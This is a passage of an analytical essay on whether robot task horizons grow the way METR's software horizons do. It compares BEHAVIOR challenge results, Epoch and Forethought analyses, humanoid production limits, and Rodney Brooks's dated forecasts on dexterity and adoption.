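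Training computation for robot models could double almost seven times before closing a hundredfold gap with today's leading language models. Both BEHAVIOR teams say that their budgets limited them. The runner-up used about 13,500 processor-hours to train its main model and 17 adapters for groups of chores. By my calculation, Larchenko and colleagues' final training run took about 2,200 processor-hours, although the two teams' processors may differ. Bigger budgets could therefore keep success rising for some time, even if each doubling of computation brings only a small gain.

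### Compared with software

METR's software trend is based on far more data. In January 2026, METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on 228 tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, was among the newest. METR kept its older estimates for models from before 2023. The table shows METR's doubling times next to those from the first BEHAVIOR comparison above.

| Data | Doubling time |
|---|---|
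| Software, models since 2019 | 196 days |
| Software, models since 2023 | 131 days |
| Software, models since 2024 | 89 days |
| BEHAVIOR chores, 2025 to 2026, β = 1 | 160 days |
| BEHAVIOR chores, 2025 to 2026, β = 1.5 | 239 days |
| BEHAVIOR chores, 2025 to 2026, β = 2 | 319 days |

The horizon for chores could thus have kept up with the long-run software trend, but it probably grew more slowly than the recent one. At 89 days per doubling, a horizon grows about 17-fold in a year. The first comparison would match that only if *β* were about 0.55, which would mean that success depends much less on task length than any of the earlier estimates suggest. If *β* were the same for chores as for software, between 0.8 and 1, the horizon for chores would have doubled every 128 to 160 days, close to the software rate since 2023.

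Even METR's rates depend on the tasks. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on its older suite and 131 days on the enlarged one, mainly because estimates for older models fell and those for recent models rose. METR also corrected a fitting mistake in March 2026, so these figures may have changed since January. Revising a suite of this size changed the doubling time by a fifth, so I wouldn't trust a rate from 50 simulated chores to within a few months.

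METR has found similar exponential trends in several other fields, with very different horizons. Exponential growth is therefore a reasonable guess for robots, but we can't infer the rate from those trends.

### Why two years don't make a trend

A straight line fits any two points perfectly, so two competitions aren't enough to tell whether growth was exponential, slowing down or a single jump. A third competition on the same chores would test this. If the horizon grows by the same factor as last time, the odds of success should too, whatever the slope. The runner-up's odds would go from 0.616 to 3, which means a success rate of 75%. The same calculation gives 83% for the winner. A best result of 60% in 2027, under the same rules, would mean growth had slowed.

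Combining different benchmarks doesn't solve the problem, because horizon estimates tend to land close to the length of the tasks in the suite. Moving from LIBERO's tasks of about 16 seconds to BEHAVIOR's six-minute chores would produce apparent growth even if robots hadn't improved. Easier test conditions can also raise the estimate. In the household data-scaling study, a policy that succeeded 85% of the time with slightly varied materials and starting positions could exceed 95% in familiar conditions. At a *β* of 1, that difference alone makes the horizon more than three times as long, nearly as much as a year's growth on BEHAVIOR.

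Company demonstrations are even less suitable for measuring growth. A line from Figure's four-minute dishwasher run in January 2026 to Xiaomi's reported half hour of housework in November gives a doubling time of about three and a half months. But neither run has a published success rate, and Xiaomi's may have consisted of many short jobs. Companies also choose which runs to show, so the longest demonstration can get longer just because more companies are filming their robots, even if the typical robot hasn't improved.

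The available tests may soon be too short to measure further growth. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that people can do physical tasks that take hours, such as painting a room or assembling a bed. Benjie Holson published harder robot challenges in January 2026. The two he called "long horizon" were taking out the rubbish and frying an egg, and neither took more than five minutes. A robot with a horizon of one to two human minutes that doubled every eight months would reach five minutes in about 11 to 19 months. Measuring growth after that would require longer tasks, and someone would have to time people doing them.

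## What follows for forecasts of physical automation?

Robots already do paid manipulation work in warehouses, where most tasks take seconds and hardly depend on one another, so a short task horizon doesn't rule out automation. A long horizon wouldn't guarantee automation, because robots also have to be reliable enough for their workplaces, cope with unfamiliar places, and be built in large numbers.

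### Which tasks could robots do in early 2026?

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), which Epoch AI published in February, rates autonomous robots on eleven manipulation tasks and three navigation tasks, using a five-level scale. At the lowest level, robots have shown only fragments of the task. At the level called "validated in lab", they have shown most of the required skills in controlled settings with reasonable reliability. At the highest level, they do the work commercially and have proven their economic value.

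| Level | Manipulation tasks |
|---|---|
| Production deployment | Picking and placing items of varying weight and fragility |
| Pilot deployment | None |
| Validated in lab | Sorting packages on a belt, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Significant limits in lab | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Early research stage | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |

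The top rating is based on two warehouse robots. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, picks and stows items as different as books and bags of sweets. It works at close to human speed in an area closed to people, and requests help when it can't handle an item. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than a person, but an employee must position it first. Roboticists interviewed by Rivière and Denain estimated that such deployments succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%. Stretch is the firmer evidence because Vulcan was officially still in a beta phase a year earlier.

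Rivière and Denain think that transfer, meaning success with new objects, rooms or tasks, limits deployment more than speed does. Robots typically take three to ten times as long as people. But a robot that takes three times as long and works 20 hours a day does as much as a person in six hours and 40 minutes. In a home, it can work while everyone is out. Most demonstrations, however, show a robot that its developer trained for one task in one setting, and a household won't retrain its robot whenever it buys new pans.

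Some of their evidence is already out of date. For package sorting, they relied on an hour-long video in which Figure's robot was about four times slower than a worker. Figure's 200-hour run in May was close to human pace, so speed no longer counts against the robots. The label "validated in lab" still fits, because the run took place in the company's own building.

Kitchen cleaning probably deserves a higher rating. Rivière and Denain knew of no robot that could load a dishwasher, put things away and wipe the surfaces. Torne and colleagues' robots at Physical Intelligence combine wiping the counter, putting food in the fridge and washing dishes by hand. I would put the task just below "validated in lab" because their work doesn't include loading a dishwasher or a published rate of full success. The same robots make a grilled cheese sandwich, but I would keep the cooking task's low rating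 because it also requires pasta, a salad and the ability to learn a new recipe from fewer than ten demonstrations.

The laundry rating covers only folding. Wai-keung Fung, a robotics researcher at Cardiff Metropolitan University, writes in *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (The Conversation, 2026) that no robot can yet reliably do the whole job, from carrying the basket and sorting the clothes to hanging and ironing them. His article appeared in October, eight months after the ratings.

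### What if the growth continues?

In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI tried to explain why language models with hour-long horizons on software tasks hadn't automated office tasks that take far less time, such as writing emails. One reason is that horizons differ enormously between kinds of work. A similar analysis based on chess would have given computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. We may likewise learn little about how well robots can do plumbing from a trend in simulated chores.

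For the chores themselves, we can work out what continued growth would mean. Let *g* be the yearly rise in the log-odds of success on a fixed set of chores. It was 1.59 between the 2025 winner of the BEHAVIOR Challenge and the 2026 runner-up. If the horizon is now *h*, the time until robots complete jobs of length *t* at a success rate *q* is

$$T = \frac{1}{g}\left[\ln\frac{q}{1-q} + \beta\ln\frac{t}{h}\right]$$

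The first term in the brackets is the improvement needed for reliability, and the second is the improvement needed for length. I take *h* to be 1.5 minutes of human time, the middle of the estimate for the 2026 winner. Where the table gives two figures, the first assumes a *β* of 1 and the second a *β* of 2.

| Required success | 1.5-minute chore | 5-minute chore | One-hour job |
|---|---|---|---|
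| 50% | Now | 0.8 to 1.5 years | 2.3 to 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.4 years | 2.1 to 2.9 years | 3.7 to 6.0 years |
| 99% | 2.9 years | 3.6 to 4.4 years | 5.2 to 7.5 years |

Raising success on the shortest chore from 50% to 99% takes 2.9 years whatever the slope. A steeper slope makes the horizon grow more slowly but also brings the 99% horizon closer to the 50% one. These two effects cancel for the shortest chore, but the slope matters a great deal for longer jobs.

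On this trend, robots would complete hour-long jobs 99% of the time in about 2032 to 2034. I wouldn't use that as a forecast. The rate comes from a single year of progress on simulated chores, and halving it would double every figure in the table. The formula also assumes that the last few failures disappear at the same rate as the first ones, but more training won't help much if, for example, the gripper is too wide for a shirt sleeve.

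### How reliable does a robot have to be?

Epoch AI suggests in an essay that real tasks often require success rates of 95% or more, though it says the right figure is unclear. Rivière and Denain think a home robot that folded laundry and cleaned with more than 90% reliability could find a large market at around $20,000. An American household that pays a cleaner the average $175 a week spends $9,100 a year, so a robot at that price would pay for itself in a little over two years if it fully replaced the cleaner.

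At a 90% success rate, a robot that does ten chores a day gets about one wrong daily. Its owner might tolerate a crumpled shirt but not a pan left on a hot stove. Rivière and Denain make a similar point about cooking, where bad timing can ruin a meal beyond repair and the worst failures are dangerous. Two tasks of the same length can therefore need very different success rates, depending on what can go wrong, but a horizon curve counts all failures equally.

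Robots can be useful with shorter task horizons when people help them. Loki Robotics says it ran cleaning robots for eight-hour shifts at campuses and offices for over six months, with people taking remote control in many unusual situations. Those runs would count as failures under METR's method, but a customer may still find them worth paying for.

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) describes how this arrangement can fail. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. The cars could treat them as stop signs, but sometimes sent remote staff requests for confirmation. The requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and stationary cars blocked junctions. One attendant could look after many robots if they got stuck independently, but a power cut or a faulty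 software update could stop them all at once.

### Can someone divide the job into short tasks?

Warehouse picking suits robots partly because each pick is a separate job. If a company can divide the rest of its work into separate jobs and check each one, it may not need robots with long task horizons.

Rivière and Denain describe the view that manufacturing is already divided into specialised steps for machines and cognitive work for people, leaving few bottlenecks that better robot hands would remove. The opposing view is that more general robots would help smaller firms that can't afford a custom assembly line. If the first view is right, even a large increase in the length of task robots can complete would change factories less than homes or building sites.

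Dividing a job into smaller tasks creates new difficulties. Epoch AI's essay points out that if it didn't, automating every one-second task would automate the entire economy. Each piece depends on the others, and when the result is bad, it can be hard to tell which piece caused it. The same is true of physical work. Wen and colleagues found that their policies did worse on subtasks in sequence than in isolation.

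Dividing a task also leaves work for people. Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, counts at least three people in every delivery by a food robot: someone who loads the food, the customer who takes it out, and a remote operator who can step in. This count overstates the extra work, because restaurant staff would also hand the food to a human courier and the customer would also take it from one. But the operator's work is extra, and a customer who can't get to the street still needs a human courier.

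The task horizon should be more useful for forecasting the automation of housework, and of jobs at small or changing sites, than the automation of factories, because nobody divides the work in an ordinary home into short tasks.

### Do skills transfer to the next site?

A factory can spend nine hours demonstrating a job that its robot will repeat for years, but a household robot would need demonstrations for every chore, and perhaps new ones after someone moves the furniture. Benjie Holson, whose household challenges Physical Intelligence attempted in 2025, told Scientific American that each step towards generalisation seems to require about ten times as much data.

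Training on many tasks first may reduce that cost. Rivière and Denain cite a Toyota Research Institute study that compared a fine-tuned pretrained model with policies trained for single tasks, using 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones. The pretrained model did as well or better on nearly all the tasks. Physical Intelligence's results for π0.7, which came out after the Epoch ratings, are encouraging evidence of transfer, but the model's 60% to 80% success rate on new tasks is far below the 99% a warehouse needs.

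Fung stresses that a skill can't be installed on another robot like an app. A fixed arm can reach across a table without falling over, while a humanoid may have to shift its hips and feet to keep its balance. To address this problem, the Open X-Embodiment research project pooled more than a million recordings from 22 types of robot. π0.7's shirt folding on unfamiliar industrial arms partly answers Fung's objection. But the old and new robots both used arms with grippers, so we can't assume the skill would transfer as well to a walking robot with fingers.

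A horizon measured on practised tasks does not show how well a robot would perform in unfamiliar homes. A forecast about homes in general should therefore use a horizon measured in homes and on objects that the developer has never used for training.

### How fast can factories build robots?

Manufacturing robots takes longer than copying software. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that companies built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They don't trust that rate, because the base is tiny and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. Production of robot arms was larger, at about 570,000, but doubled only about every eight years.

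The part most likely to run short is the precision reducer, a gearbox that trades a motor's speed for the force that a joint needs. Denain and Rivière's basic humanoid design has six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. World output is about three million and two million a year, so

$$\frac{3{,}000{,}000}{6} = \frac{2{,}000{,}000}{4} = 500{,}000 \text{ humanoids a year.}$$

This is about 30 times the output of 2025, but it assumes that nobody else buys the reducers. Hands with many joints would use more reducers, which would lower the limit. Makers can expand production, since reducers don't require clean rooms or the precision of computer chips.

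Building factories also takes time. A company in a hurry can build one in six to nine months in China. In most Western countries, it takes two years or more, or six to ten months to convert an existing car plant. Making ten million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

To estimate how much urgency speeds up production growth, Denain and Rivière looked at past surges in demand. American fighter production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War surge and 2.8-fold a year during it, so the yearly multiplier rose by a factor of 2.2. They use a range of 1.4 to 2.2 for this factor, based on the cases they consider most comparable. That range leaves out two of the six cases in their table, small drones after the invasion of Ukraine (about 1.2) and American synthetic rubber (more than 4), so the full record is less consistent than the range suggests.

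They then suppose that robots suddenly become useful for most manual work at the end of 2027, and estimate yearly humanoid production at the end of 2030. They consider 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well, especially with reducers.

At today's speeds, even three million robots would replace few of the billions of people who do physical work. Working 20 hours a day at a third of human speed, they would do the work of 2.5 million people on eight-hour shifts. At a tenth of human speed, they would do the work of 750,000.

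The end of 2027 also looks early for such a surge. If the BEHAVIOR trend continued until then, the best robots would complete just under 90% of simulated chores that take a person a minute and a half, which is far short of what most manual work requires. The task horizon doesn't change the production limits, but it probably affects when they start to matter.

### Would automated thinking speed up physical work?

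*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research organisation Forethought describes as a rough note, presents a much faster scenario. In this scenario, AI automates cognitive work first, and the resulting supply of cheap cognitive labour speeds up all physical work.

In the first stage, people still do the physical work, while AI systems watch through phones or other sensors and tell them what to do. Forethought multiplies three factors: about 2× from more productive workers, 3× from better-run organisations, and 2× from people moving from cognitive to manual jobs. It rounds the product, 12, to a tenfold increase in physical output.

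This stage depends on whether instructions can turn an average worker or firm into one of the best. It doesn't require a robot, so robots' task horizons don't limit it. The coffee-making experiment with Claude was a very small version of this arrangement, with mixed results. A larger problem is that differences between firms also reflect their equipment, customers and management, and advice can't easily change all of those.

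In the second stage, robots build more robots. Forethought estimates the initial doubling time in two ways, and both give about a year. One starts from the yearly output of American manufacturers, which is worth about half as much as their physical capital. That ratio suggests a doubling time of two years, and better direction by AI might shorten it to one.

The other is based on how soon a robot would earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot would be six times as productive, with a factor of three from working day and night and a factor of two from better direction, so it would earn $240,000 a year. At a cost of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. New factories and rushed construction lengthen this to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour in production shortens it to about one year.

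The result is very different for today's robots. A robot that works 20 hours a day at between a third and a tenth of human speed does 83% to 25% as much work as a person. It would then earn $33,000 to $10,000 a year and take three to ten years to pay for itself, not counting the cost of new factories. Forethought assumes robots that can do every physical task as well as people can, so these figures don't refute it, but they show how much of its projected speed depends on that assumption. Robots that build robots would also have to mine, repair machines and set up production lines, so they would need longer task horizons as well as greater reliability and speed.

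Better language models could bring such robots sooner. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested language models as supervisors of VLAs. The supervised system still did worse than the VLA by itself, although the best models had closed most of the gap. The strongest models already helped on tasks that the VLA couldn't do alone. GPT-6 Astra's results on selected BEHAVIOR chores are further evidence that general AI has begun to improve what robots can do. But however fast AI thinks, a 15-minute kitchen test still takes 15 minutes, and a new gearbox factory still takes time to build.

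Forethought expects physical automation to start later and proceed more slowly than cognitive automation. It expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. Its forecast that the number of robots will eventually double in days or weeks relies on tiny machines and comparisons with fruit flies and rats. Evidence from today's robots can neither support nor rule out that forecast.

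### The case for slow progress in dexterity

Brooks has built robots for decades, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and thinks hands will limit what robots can do. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argued that machine learning succeeded with speech and images only after engineers worked out what form its input should take. Speech systems, for instance, split sound into short frames and frequency bands, using methods from research on what telephone listeners need to hear. Nobody has an equivalent for touch. Companies such as Figure and Tesla train on video of people's hands, which doesn't record what the hands feel.

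He supports this with an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she took about four times as long, although she could still see the matches and feel the rest of her hand. Each human fingertip has about 1,000 sensors for light pressure, and most robot grippers have nothing comparable.

Brooks also thinks robots are learning the wrong thing. A typical policy maps what the robot senses now to its next movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. Systems such as MEM and Orchestra weaken this criticism by separating the plan from the movements, but they still adjust their plans mainly by sight.

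The best reply comes from Holson, who works with Brooks at the warehouse-robot company Robust.AI. Brooks had cited Holson's challenges as examples of tasks that people do easily and robots can't. Physical Intelligence then completed most of them without force sensors, though Holson had expected that turning a key and spreading peanut butter would require such sensors. He told Scientific American that a camera near the fingers lets the network infer force from how the rubber, the knife and the bread deform.

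This is strong evidence that cameras can replace touch in more tasks than Brooks or Holson expected, but not that they can replace it everywhere. When a reader mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who works as a law clerk, Brooks replied that she couldn't pick the right object out of a bag without seeing inside it. I find this convincing for bags and pockets, but an employer can often rearrange a job so that the robot can see what it is doing.

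Several of the objections in Brooks's January scorecard are also out of date. He wrote that humanoids grasped painfully slowly, had batteries that lasted minutes and couldn't recharge themselves, but Figure's package run has since contradicted all three claims. His objections about using many fingers at once and physically supporting elderly people still hold.

So does his warning about falls. Doubling a robot's height multiplies its mass by eight, and he estimates that the energy in a fall rises at least as much, so he advises people to stay three metres from a full-sized walking robot. Holson agrees that balancing on legs is dangerous and prefers arms on a wheeled base, which removes much of the danger where there are no stairs.

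Brooks's argument about touch hardly depends on the task horizon. A robot could complete half-hour jobs by sight and still fail every time it tried to find a key in a pocket. If he is right, the average horizon could keep growing while robots remained unable to do some very short tasks.

### Adoption takes longer than invention

Even capable robots might spread slowly. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), Brooks separates research, hype, deployment at scale and change to the whole economy. He estimates that a research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach solid laboratory demonstrations. He says software often takes 20 years or more to spread, and hardware takes longer. Technologies that reshaped the economy needed more than 50 years of continuous deployment at scale to do so.

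His main example is the self-driving car. He attended a talk in 1987 that showed one on a German motorway, and he rode in a predecessor of Waymo's cars in 2012. In 2026, Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the city's cars. He doesn't use task horizons in this reasoning, and a robot that could work unaided for a full day would face the same delays from supply chains, customer support and cautious buyers.

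When a reader asked whether these cycles were getting shorter, Brooks answered that people always think their own time is different. That may be true, but it doesn't show whether measured adoption times have shortened. His scorecard includes a faster case, SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, whose launches grew by 38% a year for eight years, about a 13-fold increase. It is also unclear when the 50 years should start for robots. A computer-controlled arm was stacking blocks at MIT in 1961, and industrial arms have worked in factories for about 60 years, so part of that period may already have passed.

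### Forecasts with dates

Some forecasts are specific enough to check. Those in the table come from Brooks, Holson and Metaculus, a platform that combines many people's forecasts. In 2018, Brooks set his dates for robot hands, home navigation and elder care, and he reviewed them in July 2026.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Would a longer horizon help? |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | 74% chance of a general-purpose robot that learns new tasks and costs about $20,000 by 2030 | Only slightly |
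| Holson, 2026 | Home robots are at least six years away | Yes, with better reliability |
| Brooks, January 2026 | Dexterity in deployed robots will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036 | Hardly |
| Brooks, July 2026 | Dexterous hands will become generally available between 2030 and 2040 | No |
| Brooks, July 2026 | A robot that can get around almost any US home will go on sale no earlier than 2030, and at an affordable price no earlier than 2035 | No, this concerns navigation |
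| Brooks, July 2026 | No robot will help elderly people physically with several tasks before 2028, and probably not until much later | Partly, after safety and touch |

The forecasts conflict less than they seem to. Rivière and Denain list one humanoid at $20,000 and another at $13,500, so the price in the Metaculus question is already realistic. A robot could also learn a new ten-second task without being able to clean a kitchen. Holson originally estimated at least 15 years and shortened that after the results on his challenges, but he compares the remaining progress to Waymo's. Waymo was driving on public roads in 2009, and he could buy a ride in 2024.

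Brooks's prediction for 2036 is hard to score because he gives no threshold for "pathetic" and says dexterity may improve markedly and still be pathetic. His prediction could therefore hold even if robots folded most of the world's hotel towels.

A separate Metaculus question covers widespread use of robots in American homes before 2033. In July 2026, forecasters expected 3.71 of its criteria to be met. Because this is a count rather than a probability, it can't be compared directly with the 74%.

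The production figures are enough to reject the popular claim that 10% of American households will have humanoids by 2030, which Brooks quotes the head of a humanoid company as expecting. With roughly 130 million households in the United States, that would take 13 million robots. In Denain and Rivière's scenario, the whole world would clearly be able to build only 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, after three years of extraordinary demand.
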